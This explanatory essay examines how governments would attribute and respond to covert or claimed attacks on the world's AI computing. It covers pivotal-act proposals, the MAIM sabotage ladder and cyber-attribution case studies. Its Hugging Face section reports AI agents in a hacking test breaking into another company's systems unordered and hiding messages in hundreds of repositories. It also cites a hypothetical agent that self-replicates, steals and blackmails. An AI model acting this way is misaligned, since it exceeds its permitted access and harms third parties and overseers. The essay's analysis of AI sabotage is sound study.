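# Covert and Openly Claimed Attacks on the World's AI Computing: Attribution, Blame and Retaliation

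## What a hidden and a declared attack on AI computing would be

AI compute consists of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence, and the data centres that house them. Some writers on AI risk have discussed disabling all of it so that nobody can build a system that escapes human control. The attacker might stay hidden or claim responsibility, and governments, armed forces and the public would probably react differently in the two cases. Nobody has carried out an attack on that scale, so any account of the reaction rests on analogy with smaller events, such as the sabotage of one country's weapons programme or drone strikes on a few buildings.

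### Why the argument settles on chips

Developers make AI systems from data, algorithms and computing power, and of these only computing power consists of physical machines that need buildings and electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how chips can be used to regulate AI, names four properties that make chips easier to govern than the other ingredients. Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it often needs thousands of chips at one site that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are also excludable, meaning that a government can deny someone access to a machine far more easily than to an algorithm or a trained model. Officials can count chips. And a few companies dominate the key steps in making them, from designing the chips to building the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

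In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) report a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power that went into an AI model and its performance on standard tests. They want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. The correlation is weaker evidence for the importance of chips than it looks, because newer models usually had better algorithms as well as more chips. Still, it explains why people who want to stop AI development look at hardware first.

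Ownership of AI computing is concentrated too. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by the research group Epoch AI. The exact share is uncertain because the count misses some owners. Epoch AI estimates the size of the stock from financial reports and analysts' figures. In January 2026 its published estimates put the total at more than the equivalent of 15 million H100s (an Nvidia processor that analysts use as a unit), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. They put the stock's power needs at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

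*Computing Power* discusses chip registries, reporting rules and caps, and does not argue for destroying hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty with much stricter limits. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and monitor any above 10²². Nobody could keep more than sixteen H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips. A purely physical attack would have a limited effect because it would leave this know-how in place.

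### The pivotal act

The idea of removing the chips by force comes from a separate debate about what the first developer of a very powerful AI should do with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that restraint by the leading developers only buys time, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimates that two years after the first actor can destroy the world, five more will be able to. He also argues that building a weak, harmless AI does not help, because the next developer can still build a strong one. He concludes that the first developer must use its system for a pivotal act, a single action after which no one could build a catastrophic AI.

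Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term more broadly, as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Some of the candidates it lists destroy nothing, such as making a few humans far more intelligent than anyone alive.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", or in other versions to melt them. He imagines nanomachines finding and destroying these graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs, across the planet. He states in the same passage that he does not advocate this. Nanomachines released into the open world would be needlessly hard to make safe, and he has called the act unrealistic. He uses it as an illustration, a "mild overestimate" of the power that a real pivotal act would take.

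The question of how governments would react remains even though Yudkowsky backs away from nanomachines. He also writes that every known pivotal act lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that mainstream politics will entertain, so the acts he does take seriously would presumably alarm governments about as much as this one.

### Who the author might be

By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the attack would naturally come from whoever controls the first sufficiently powerful AI, which at present would most likely be a company. A company has no army and its own country's police can reach it, and early readers of his example asked whether the authorities would simply seize the company and its AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* also objects to leaving the whole change to one person, institution or AI system, because being an institution willing to carry out a pivotal act has side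 effects that might outweigh the benefit or prevent the act from happening.

Hendrycks and colleagues have states in mind as the attackers, and they assume intelligence services and armed forces that no company has. The third possible attacker is a coalition. Scher and colleagues propose one led by the United States and China, because a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their outline of enforcement starts with export controls and sanctions and ends with disrupting the development of superintelligence "if needed". Such a coalition would act against holdouts and would have little reason to destroy all the world's chips, since it plans to keep them running under supervision.

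An AI system might also act without authorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "unleashed" agent, released by one individual, which copies itself into scattered data centres, steals money and blackmails opponents. They do not describe one attacking AI computing, and an AI that destroyed every chip would have nothing left to run on. The possibility still complicates attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and who ordered it. Investigators could trace an attack to a particular AI system and find that nobody had ordered it.

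### The MAIM ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues give the fullest account of states attacking each other's AI infrastructure. They describe a deterrence regime, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They model it on nuclear deterrence and believe the AI powers are already in it. Critics dispute MAIM's premises, and *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reviews their objections.

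Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible acts on a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, in which intelligence agencies read a rival developer's communications and study its facilities without damaging anything. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers steal a model or secretly spoil its training, so that the finished system performs poorly and its makers may not learn why.

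Overt sabotage is a cyberattack that plainly disrupts a data centre or its power supply. Physical strikes on individual data centres or their power supplies form the fourth rung, though Hendrycks and colleagues think states will probably not need them. The top rung is broader hostilities, in which states threaten things unrelated to AI. The paper's diagram also puts a large-scale attack on many data centres on this rung, so the closest case to a global attack in their scheme is already close to general war.

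The ladder sorts acts by how visible and how violent the damage is, but not by whether the attacker claims responsibility. A cyberattack can be overt in this sense even if nobody knows who carried it out, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace. They also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. An attack by an unknown party fits poorly with that aim.

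A larger difference is who gets hurt. Every rung of MAIM's escalation ladder targets a rival's project, while an attack on the world's AI computing would also damage the property of bystanders. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections partly so that states can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves consumers, and can spare the second. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of MAIM, forecasts that states will have little difficulty justifying the disruption of a rival's attempt at superintelligence, at home or abroad. Even if that forecast is right, it does not apply to attacks on bystanders' property.

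A global attack would mostly harm bystanders. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers. Google's share, for example, serves its AI laboratory, its other internal work and its cloud customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) includes Chinese customers as well as American companies among the owners. An American attacker would therefore destroy mostly American property. A Chinese attacker would destroy China's own chips along with everyone else's, and either would ruin equipment that its allies depend on.

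A global attack on AI computing would change how deterrence works as well as who is harmed. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), one injured state faces one or two obvious suspects and can threaten to sabotage their AI projects in return. After a global attack, every AI power is a victim, perhaps including the culprit, and no AI projects are left to threaten, so any retaliation would have to target something else.

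### Noticing the damage and knowing the author

A "covert" attack can mean one whose damage nobody notices or one whose attacker nobody can identify. Iran's strikes on Amazon's cloud business in 2026 show the difference. When a data centre in the United Arab Emirates caught fire in March, the damage was public before Amazon had stated the cause. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* recounts that the company at first said only that "objects" had struck the data centre, and named drones in a later update.

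In July the order was reversed, and a claim of responsibility came before any damage had been verified. Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had destroyed an Amazon data centre's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reported the claim with no independent confirmation and no comment from Amazon or Bahrain.

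The two questions yield three possibilities, and a known author may or may not admit the act, which makes four.

| Outcome | Do the victims notice the damage? | Do they know the author? | Does the author accept responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected | No | No | No |
| Detected but untraced | Yes | No | No |
| Open secret | Yes | Yes, widely | Not officially |
| Claimed | Yes | Yes, if the claim is true | Yes, publicly |

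An attack can move down this table over time. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. Its makers meant it to go unnoticed, but researchers found it, and observers came to attribute it to the United States and Israel. Neither country has officially acknowledged it, so the standard example of covert sabotage is now an open secret. Other attackers claim responsibility from the start, which puts their attacks in the bottom row. In another statement, the Revolutionary Guards named an Oracle site in Dubai and an Amazon site in Bahrain as their targets and presented the strikes as a response to the killing of Iranians, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*. The state, company or coalition that makes such a statement is the claimant.

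A global loss of AI compute could not go unnoticed. Sabotage goes undetected when its effects resemble ordinary bad luck, as when one training run out of many yields a disappointing model, but that is a slight loss to a single project. An attack meant to halt AI development has to stop the machines, and most of them are serving users. In 2024, *Computing Power* already put the majority of AI compute in inference, which means running finished models for users, and services such as search and translation reached billions of people. Those users would see the services fail, and power companies would be very unlikely to miss a drop of more than 10 gigawatts in demand. Yudkowsky similarly argues that nobody would get a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, his own example, "because people will notice".

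The strikes of March 2026 give a small-scale idea of how quickly an attack on data centres would become known. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that damage to three facilities caused outages in banking and payments, and Amazon described the damage publicly within days. The disruption stayed regional. AP reported in *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that Amazon groups its data centres in 39 regions and told customers to move their work out of the Middle East. Hindustan Times reported in *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) that the damaged Amazon sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in September.

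This case is a poor guide to how fast victims would identify an unknown attacker, because these were general cloud facilities in the middle of an open war and everyone had a suspect from the first hour. It is stronger evidence that victims would notice the damage. It probably understates how noticeable a global loss would be, since customers would have no other region to move to.

Owners could still disagree for a while about the cause. A fire at one site can pass for an accident, and even a worldwide failure might at first look like a defect or a natural event. But the world's AI chips include designs from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and they are held by rival companies and by countries that distrust one another. The more of these chips failed together, the harder it would be to believe it was a coincidence, and the sooner governments would start looking for an attacker.

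## How investigators trace an attack to its author

To attribute an attack, investigators have to find out which machines or weapons the attacker used, who operated them, and who gave the order. Answering one of these questions may not answer the next. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) illustrates the difference with an invented break-in at a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, but an intruder called George has taken it over from a keyboard in Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. Two weeks earlier, the head of the group had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who mentioned having problems with some activity at the San Francisco site.

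Investigators could attribute this attack to Karen's computer, to George or to the Russian state, and Lin argues that the right answer depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. A victim who wants to stop the damage needs to trace the attack to the computer, and a prosecutor needs to trace it to George. A government considering retaliation needs to know whether the remark at dinner amounted to an instruction, which is partly a legal and political judgement. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, a paper on states that delegate attacks to outsiders, treats such arrangements as a serious obstacle to holding the sponsor to account.

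Physical attacks raise the same questions. A missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. The Dutch-led Joint Investigation Team worked out the type of missile from its fragments, and in 2018 it traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. A Dutch court convicted three men in 2022 for their part in the attack. When the team suspended its work in 2023, it still could not identify the crew that fired the missile or who had ordered them to fire.

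### What each kind of evidence can show

Investigators trace an intruder back from computer to computer using network records, which list which machine contacted which, and when. In Lin's example, they would start with the address of Karen's computer and ask her internet provider for the subscriber's name, which the provider may no longer have. They would then search her computer for traces of the one that connected to it. If a machine is abroad, they need a foreign government's help or have to break into it themselves. At best, the trail leads to the computer where the attack began, but it does not identify the person who used it.

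Malware analysis can connect one attack to another. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the example of Duqu, a spying program that shared rare pieces of code with Stuxnet, which made researchers fairly sure that the same people had written both. Analysts also look at the language settings of the computer used to write the code and the hours when the attackers were active. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the officers' servers were active during Shanghai business hours, except at lunchtime. Rid and Buchanan warn that language settings and working hours are easy to fake. Investigators use them to support a theory for which they already have other evidence.

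Investigators can sometimes identify the organisation behind an attack because one of its members was careless. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, linked an alias used in a series of break-ins to a man named Chen Ping. He then found Chen's online photo album, where a folder called "office" held pictures of military hats and a building. Hartley matched the building to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

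In a physical attack, investigators usually identify the organisation first and may never learn who the individuals were. Debris can show what kind of weapon the attacker used and often who made it, but the maker may not be the attacker, because states sell weapons and give them to allies. Aircraft are easier to attribute. Rid and Buchanan note that a country bombed by Israeli F-15s could recognise the air force from the type of aircraft and the flight path without knowing any pilot's name.

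Satellite images can show preparations as well as damage. They helped in the investigation of Moonlight Maze, a long series of break-ins at American government agencies that came to light in 1998. The computer evidence overwhelmed the FBI at first. Defense Department investigators then joined in and combined that evidence with intercepts and human sources. They also searched old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. From all this evidence, they attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

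Investigators are most likely to learn who ordered the attack from intercepted messages and informants, because these can reveal conversations between the planners, such as a minister and a general, that log files cannot record. But informants can lie or repeat rumours, and an intercept may catch only a subordinate guessing what his superiors want. Investigators therefore look for agreement between sources that could not have influenced each other.

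### Combining the evidence

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers. Technical analysts establish how the attack worked. Operational analysts combine those findings with intelligence and knowledge of the political situation, and develop competing explanations of what kind of attacker would do this. At the strategic level, senior analysts and political leaders decide who was responsible and why, and are supposed to challenge the preferred explanation before they accept it. The work does not always follow that order, because an intelligence agency may hear of an operation before any technician notices it, and then tell the technicians where to look.

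The answers become less certain from one layer to the next. A technician may be able to prove how an intruder got in, but nobody can prove a motive from code. This is why Rid and Buchanan emphasize aperture, intelligence officers' term for the range of sources investigators can use. They think only states have a wide enough range to attribute the most sophisticated operations with confidence, even though private companies publish the most useful reports.

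Prejudice also matters more when investigators ask who ordered an attack. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that local Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran had ordered it, even without good evidence of a link. After an attack on the world's AI computing, analysts in Washington and Beijing would each start with a suspect in mind, and they would probably have less evidence about who ordered the attack than about any other part of the case.

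### How sure a government is

Because certainty is rare, intelligence agencies state how confident they are. Rid and Buchanan want governments and security companies to do the same in public, in words that admit an estimate could be wrong. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence set out three levels in *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018). High confidence means the evidence and its context leave no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the case is clear and convincing, with only circumstantial evidence against anyone else. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps.

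American analysts state probability separately from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. "Almost certain", for instance, means a chance of 95 to 99 per cent. An analyst could think a suspect is probably responsible but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on one informant. Analysts do not get these figures by counting past successes and failures, as a weather forecaster can. Each government decides for itself how much certainty it needs before it acts, and it might expel diplomats at a level of confidence far too low to justify a bombing.

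### Why governments keep the proof secret

A government that knows who was behind an attack still has to decide whether to name them in public. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Smeets treat this as a separate decision with its own risks. They argue that governments should weigh their relations with the suspect, their allies' positions and the law, and that more public attribution is not always better. A government may prefer to complain in private, or to wait until its allies are ready to name the attacker at the same time.

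A government may also have proof that it cannot safely publish. If it publishes an intercepted call, the people on the line learn that someone was listening and change their habits. Naming a detail that only a few people knew could get an informant killed. American agencies faced a similar problem in 2014, when they attributed an attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. According to Lin, they reportedly relied in part on monitoring tools they had placed in advance in systems an adversary might use. Publishing the data would have exposed the tools.

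Governments therefore often publish very little. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, described the attack on Saudi Aramco in a speech and mentioned Iran's ambitions in cyberspace a few paragraphs later. Newspapers took this as an accusation, though he had not directly accused Iran or given any evidence. The 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers named the accused and six victim organisations. It too contained few forensic details, but Rid and Buchanan think it made the American case more credible. They argue that agencies are usually too secretive, because outsiders who can examine the evidence may find mistakes or add to it, and other possible victims can defend themselves better.

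Eichensehr (2020) makes a related case for many attributors, public and private. Several writers have proposed a single international body to attribute cyberattacks, and she would add one to the existing attributors without replacing them. Having many attributors seems even more important for an attack on AI compute, since the governments with the best intelligence would also be among the suspects. Few people in China or the United States would accept the other country's findings on trust.

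### NotPetya: eight months to a public answer

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not restore the files. Security researchers found within days that the attackers had spread it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia on 1 July.

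Ukraine's allies took much longer to accuse Russia publicly. By November 2017 the CIA had concluded with high confidence that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was responsible, the Washington Post reported in January 2018. Britain and the United States made their accusations on 15 February, and Australia, Canada, Denmark and New Zealand did so on the same day or the next. Russia denied responsibility. Some of the delay after November was therefore spent deciding what to say and who would say it.

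The British statement addressed two of the three questions separately. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, assessed that the Russian military was almost certainly responsible. The government then cited that assessment and the broader context as grounds for its own judgement that the Kremlin was to blame. The government did not publish the intelligence behind the Centre's assessment or any order from the Kremlin.

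Security companies had long tracked the suspected group under an invented name, Sandworm. Lee's *The Problems with Seeking and Avoiding True Attribution to Cyber Attacks* distinguishes this kind of grouping, which helps analysts find patterns, from "true attribution" to a person, organisation or state. Researchers can correctly link five attacks to one group without knowing which country it works for. American prosecutors named individuals only in October 2020, more than three years after NotPetya, when they charged six GRU officers.

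### Olympic Destroyer: clues that pointed the wrong way

On 9 February 2018, six days before the joint accusation over NotPetya, malware disrupted the website of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, and the stadium's wireless network during the opening ceremony. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer. Security companies soon found code in it that resembled North Korean, Chinese and Russian malware, and analysts disagreed about who was responsible.

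The most persuasive clue pointed to North Korea. Programs can contain a hidden record of the tools used to build them, and the record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from malware that researchers had attributed to North Korean hackers. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then compared the record with the rest of the program and found that the listed tools could not have built it. It concluded in March that someone had copied the record to mislead researchers.

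By then, American officials had told the Washington Post that the GRU was behind the attack and had tried to make it look like North Korea's work. The October 2020 indictment charged GRU officers over both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya.

Investigators recognised the deception in about a month, and nobody retaliated against North Korea meanwhile. But the stakes were low. A government that had lost its data centres might not have waited that long, especially if the first match had confirmed what it already believed. The case also shows why a perfect match deserves suspicion when it rests on something an outsider could have copied. To help recognise such false flags, experts in Britain interviewed for *Cyber Attribution* (2020) recommended mixed teams and training technical staff in politics, so that somebody asks whether the apparent culprit had any reason to attack.

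### Hugging Face: four days to an unexpected answer

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had got into its systems earlier that month. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents, which nobody was likely to suspect, were probably responsible.

In its August technical report, OpenAI describes how its investigators made the connection. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and on 17 July it asked the company whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff linked the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills but did not yet see a connection to Hugging Face.

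While following up the alert, OpenAI found that the agents had been storing files in an account with an outside company. On 20 July, it discovered login credentials for Hugging Face among those files. It contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the breach. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack through this exchange, which Willison (2026) picks out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

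That match alone did not prove much, because users had left some of the credentials exposed on the internet, where other people could have found them. OpenAI took it only as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that it had found both the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation, which made a coincidence look very unlikely. OpenAI told the public the next day.

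OpenAI might have identified the source of the breach sooner. After an alert on 27 June, before the breach, its staff found similar behaviour in the same kind of test but decided they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings.

The machines used to break into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. No person was at the keyboard. Agents running on two of OpenAI's models carried out the intrusion, and an unreleased research model did most of it. Nobody had ordered it. OpenAI says the agents broke in while trying to solve their test, and Hugging Face's engineers read the evidence similarly. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them, Adrien Carreira, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do.

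Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate its key findings and asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. The two organisations published 91 pages in August, but OpenAI had limited their review to the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The tracing happened a week later, so the main source for it is OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. However, Hugging Face took part in the decisive exchange and could have contradicted a false account.

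Four days is a very short time, and investigators of a deliberate attack cannot expect to be as quick. OpenAI had the records, was looking for the cause and called the victim. A hostile government would not have helped investigators in any of these ways.

### Are larger attacks easier to trace?

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution tends to get easier as attacks get bigger. Victims rarely spend much on tracing a petty theft, so thieves stay anonymous. An ambitious attack takes more preparation and touches more systems, so the attacker has more chances to make a mistake and the victim has more reason to spend heavily on an investigation. Lindsay uses this to explain why minor anonymous cyberattacks are common and grave ones are rare.

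Rid and Buchanan also observe that the damage largely determines how much a victim invests in the search, and that a company may drop the matter if it sees no harm. They add that a single error can expose an attacker who wants to stay anonymous, which reverses the common saying in computer security that an attacker needs to succeed only once.

NotPetya fits the argument fairly well. It did enormous damage, several governments investigated, and prosecutors eventually named individual officers. The evidence that larger attacks are traced faster is weaker. In two of the largest recent cases, the joint accusation over NotPetya came almost eight months after the attack, and German prosecutors took nearly two years to obtain their first arrest warrant for the 2022 Nord Stream pipeline bombings. The Hugging Face breach did far less damage and took days to trace. Speed seems to depend at least as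 much on who cooperates as on the size of the attack.

More evidence can also mean more false evidence, as the analysts of Olympic Destroyer found. The known cases are a biased sample too, because a serious attack that was mistaken for an equipment failure would not be counted. This bias matters less for the loss of the world's AI computing, which people would not mistake for an accident for long.

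Lindsay's argument probably holds for an attack of that size, in the sense that investigators would probably identify the attacker eventually. Every major intelligence agency would work on the case, and to stay hidden, the attacker would have to have made no revealing mistake in any of the countries involved. But Rid and Buchanan list time as one of the main limits on attribution, and warn that political events can move faster than the investigation. A sound conclusion that took months to reach would be little help to a government under pressure to respond within a week.

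### When the attack damages the investigators' own computers

Lindsay also assumes that investigators can still do their work. An attack on AI compute might destroy evidence, disable the tools analysts use to read it, and keep the people who understand it busy with repairs.

Evidence often survives an attack because it is not all in one place. The attack on Saudi Aramco disabled 30,000 workstations, and NotPetya wrecked computers in many countries. But researchers found the source of the NotPetya infection on the servers of an accounting software firm, without having to recover every victim's machine. At OpenAI, the crucial credentials were in an account with another company, and staff had preserved the files. If those files had vanished along with the agents' own machines, the two companies might have taken much longer to realise they were looking at the same event.

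Investigators who lost their AI tools could go back to slower methods, provided that the damage stopped at AI chips. Ordinary processors run most of the equipment that keeps network records, and satellites and listening posts collect data without an AI data centre. The investigators of Moonlight Maze had no modern AI, and neither did the researchers who traced the Chinese army unit in 2014. Investigators would struggle more if the attacker had used large numbers of AI agents, which can leave behind more activity than people can read. OpenAI's responders had to disable 311 file repositories that its agents had been using to pass messages.

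The loss of whole buildings would be worse, because data centres that house AI chips usually contain ordinary servers and storage too. Companies would lose some of the logs investigators need, and the specialists who could interpret the rest would be trying to restore computer systems at hospitals and banks. Rid and Buchanan list scarce skills among the limits on attribution even in normal times.

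Some countries would lose more of these abilities than others. An intelligence agency with its own protected computers could keep investigating, while a small country that rented its computing from an American company might have to rely on what others told it. That would leave the investigation to a few powerful states, which the rest of the world would have reason to suspect. A government whose systems had survived unusually well would be in the best position to find the attacker, but it would also have to explain why its systems had survived.

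## Guessing the attacker from the ability the attack reveals

Governments would suspect somebody within hours of losing their AI computing. Until forensic evidence arrived, officials would reason from what they already knew about the possible attackers. They would ask who was able to do it, who wanted to, and whose machines were still working.

Which machines survived is the easiest clue to misread. A data centre might escape because it uses an unusual chip or has no outside connection, and an attacker who expected people to look for survivors could sacrifice some of its own equipment. Being hit doesn't clear a suspect either. Stuxnet infected thousands of computers in places such as India and the United States (Singer, 2015, *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons on the Ethics of Cyberweapons*), yet most observers came to believe the United States had helped build it.

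Ability would probably narrow the list of suspects more than motive would, because few of them could carry out such a difficult attack. Many parties would have a motive. A state losing the AI race might want to stop it, as might a state that feared a rival would lose control of its systems. A developer might have decided that a pivotal act was the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### How analysts came to suspect two governments over Stuxnet

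A Belarusian antivirus company found the Stuxnet worm in June 2010 on a computer in Iran that kept restarting, according to Baezner and Robin's *Stuxnet* (2018). The discovery became public on 12 July. Nine days later, *The Hackers Behind Stuxnet* (2010), by two researchers at the American security company Symantec, discussed who might have written the worm.

The researchers started with the skills and resources the attackers must have had. The worm exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, that affected every version of Windows. It hid itself and carried valid digital certificates belonging to two innocent companies. The attackers also knew a great deal about software that controls industrial machinery. The researchers thought a lone hacker unlikely, because nobody could have put all this together in a weekend. A disgruntled employee might have known the industrial software,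 but probably could not also have found the Windows flaw and obtained two certificates. That left commercial rivals, a government, nationalist hackers and terrorists as suspects.

The researchers also saw a reason to doubt that a government was responsible. After the first certificate was discovered, the attackers used the second one on a very similar file, and security companies spotted it immediately. The researchers reasoned that a state might have gone into hiding and saved the second certificate for later. They knew that the worm could steal industrial design documents but described the attackers' final motive as unclear.

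In August Symantec found that the worm's purpose was sabotage. About 60 per cent of the infected computers were in Iran, and experts traced the infections to five Iranian organisations. The worm looked for devices in groups of 164, which is how the enrichment plant at Natanz arranged its centrifuges. By December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American non-profit that monitors Iran's nuclear programme, had confirmed the match.

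The work involved also impressed the researchers. Schneier's *The Stuxnet Worm* quotes one from the Russian company Kaspersky who considered an earlier break-in at Google and dozens of other large companies child's play by comparison. Symantec estimated that a core team of five to ten people had spent six months on the worm, not counting testers and managers. A large company or a rich criminal gang could have paid for that, but the attackers' goal and knowledge were stronger evidence of a state. A criminal would have earned nothing by breaking Iran's centrifuges. The attackers also had detailed knowledge of a secretive plant and somewhere to test the worm. They probably had a person to carry it in too, because the plant's network had no internet connection.

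Experts who considered both the evidence and the motive named the United States and Israel. Iran had already accused Western countries more broadly, and NATO in particular, in September 2010.

Symantec's researchers found the words "myrtus" and "guava" in a Stuxnet file path, noted that guava belongs to the myrtle family, and left readers to speculate. The words are weak evidence, because someone who wanted to mislead investigators could easily have planted them. It would have been much harder to fake knowledge of how the centrifuges at Natanz were grouped.

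### The official silence afterwards

In 2012 the New York Times published a detailed account of the operation, which it said had temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges. BBC News' *Iran Stuxnet Leak Probe* reports that the Justice Department later told James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that he was a target of its inquiry into the leak.

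By March 2015 the inquiry had stalled. Officials feared that a trial could force the government to confirm a joint operation with Israel, according to a Washington Post article that The Algemeiner reprinted as *Leak Investigation Stalled Amid Fears of Prosecution Confirming US-Israel Operation Against Iran* (2015).

The inquiry made the attribution more believable, because governments seldom investigate the leak of a false story. But the leaks limit what we can learn from Stuxnet about guessing an attacker from ability. Analysts had a good theory in 2010, but it became widely accepted partly because insiders seem to have talked, and it might otherwise have remained a plausible guess.

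### Why nuclear terrorism would be hard to hide

Lieber and Press (2013), in *The Sham of All Fears*, apply similar reasoning to a government that secretly gives terrorists a nuclear weapon. A leader who did not fear retaliation could use the bomb directly. Giving it to terrorists therefore makes sense only if the leader expects to stay anonymous, but Lieber and Press argue that the victim would identify the terrorist group and then its sponsor.

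Lieber and Press use records of conventional terrorism for the first step, since there are no nuclear cases. Investigators identified those responsible for 40 per cent of attacks that killed no more than four people and 73 per cent of those that killed over 100, according to the summary in *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2013). On the territory of the United States and its major allies, they identified the group behind 36 of the 37 attacks that killed ten or more, or 97 per cent. *Article Review 25* (Leah, 2013) puts the rate for all attacks at 40 to 45 per cent. Lieber and Press think the rate rises because countries search harder after worse attacks.

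The second step depends on there being few suspects. A government would give a nuclear weapon only to a trusted group that had carried out difficult operations before. Few such groups have a state sponsor, and those that do typically have only one. When Lieber and Press were writing, Pakistan was the only country sponsoring terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

They also think that experts worry too much about nuclear forensics, which matches a bomb's material to the reactor or enrichment plant it came from. Their policy brief, the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, credits phone intercepts, informants, routine police work and tips from allies with most past successes. Press adds that the United States firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them.

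### How far the argument applies to AI computing

After a global attack on AI computing, governments would use the same intercepts and informants, and most of the damage would be in the United States and allied countries, where the 97 per cent figure comes from. But the figures relate effort to deaths, and an attack on chips might kill few people directly. Governments would probably search just as hard after economic damage, though Lieber and Press did not measure that.

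The 97 per cent figure also measures only how often investigators identified the terrorist group. One reader asked Lieber and Press how many of these attributions depended on the group admitting the attack. This matters because a covert attacker admits nothing, whereas terrorists often want publicity. Intelligence agencies also watch terrorist groups closely, but may know much less about the plans of an AI company in their own country.

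The short list of sponsors carries over least well. It depends on knowing who has a bomb or the material to make one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objects that the world's stockpiles hold some 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and that terrorists are more likely to steal material than to receive a weapon from a government. Leah points out that the supplier might be an individual, such as the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan. An AI model is easier to steal than uranium in one respect, because the thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

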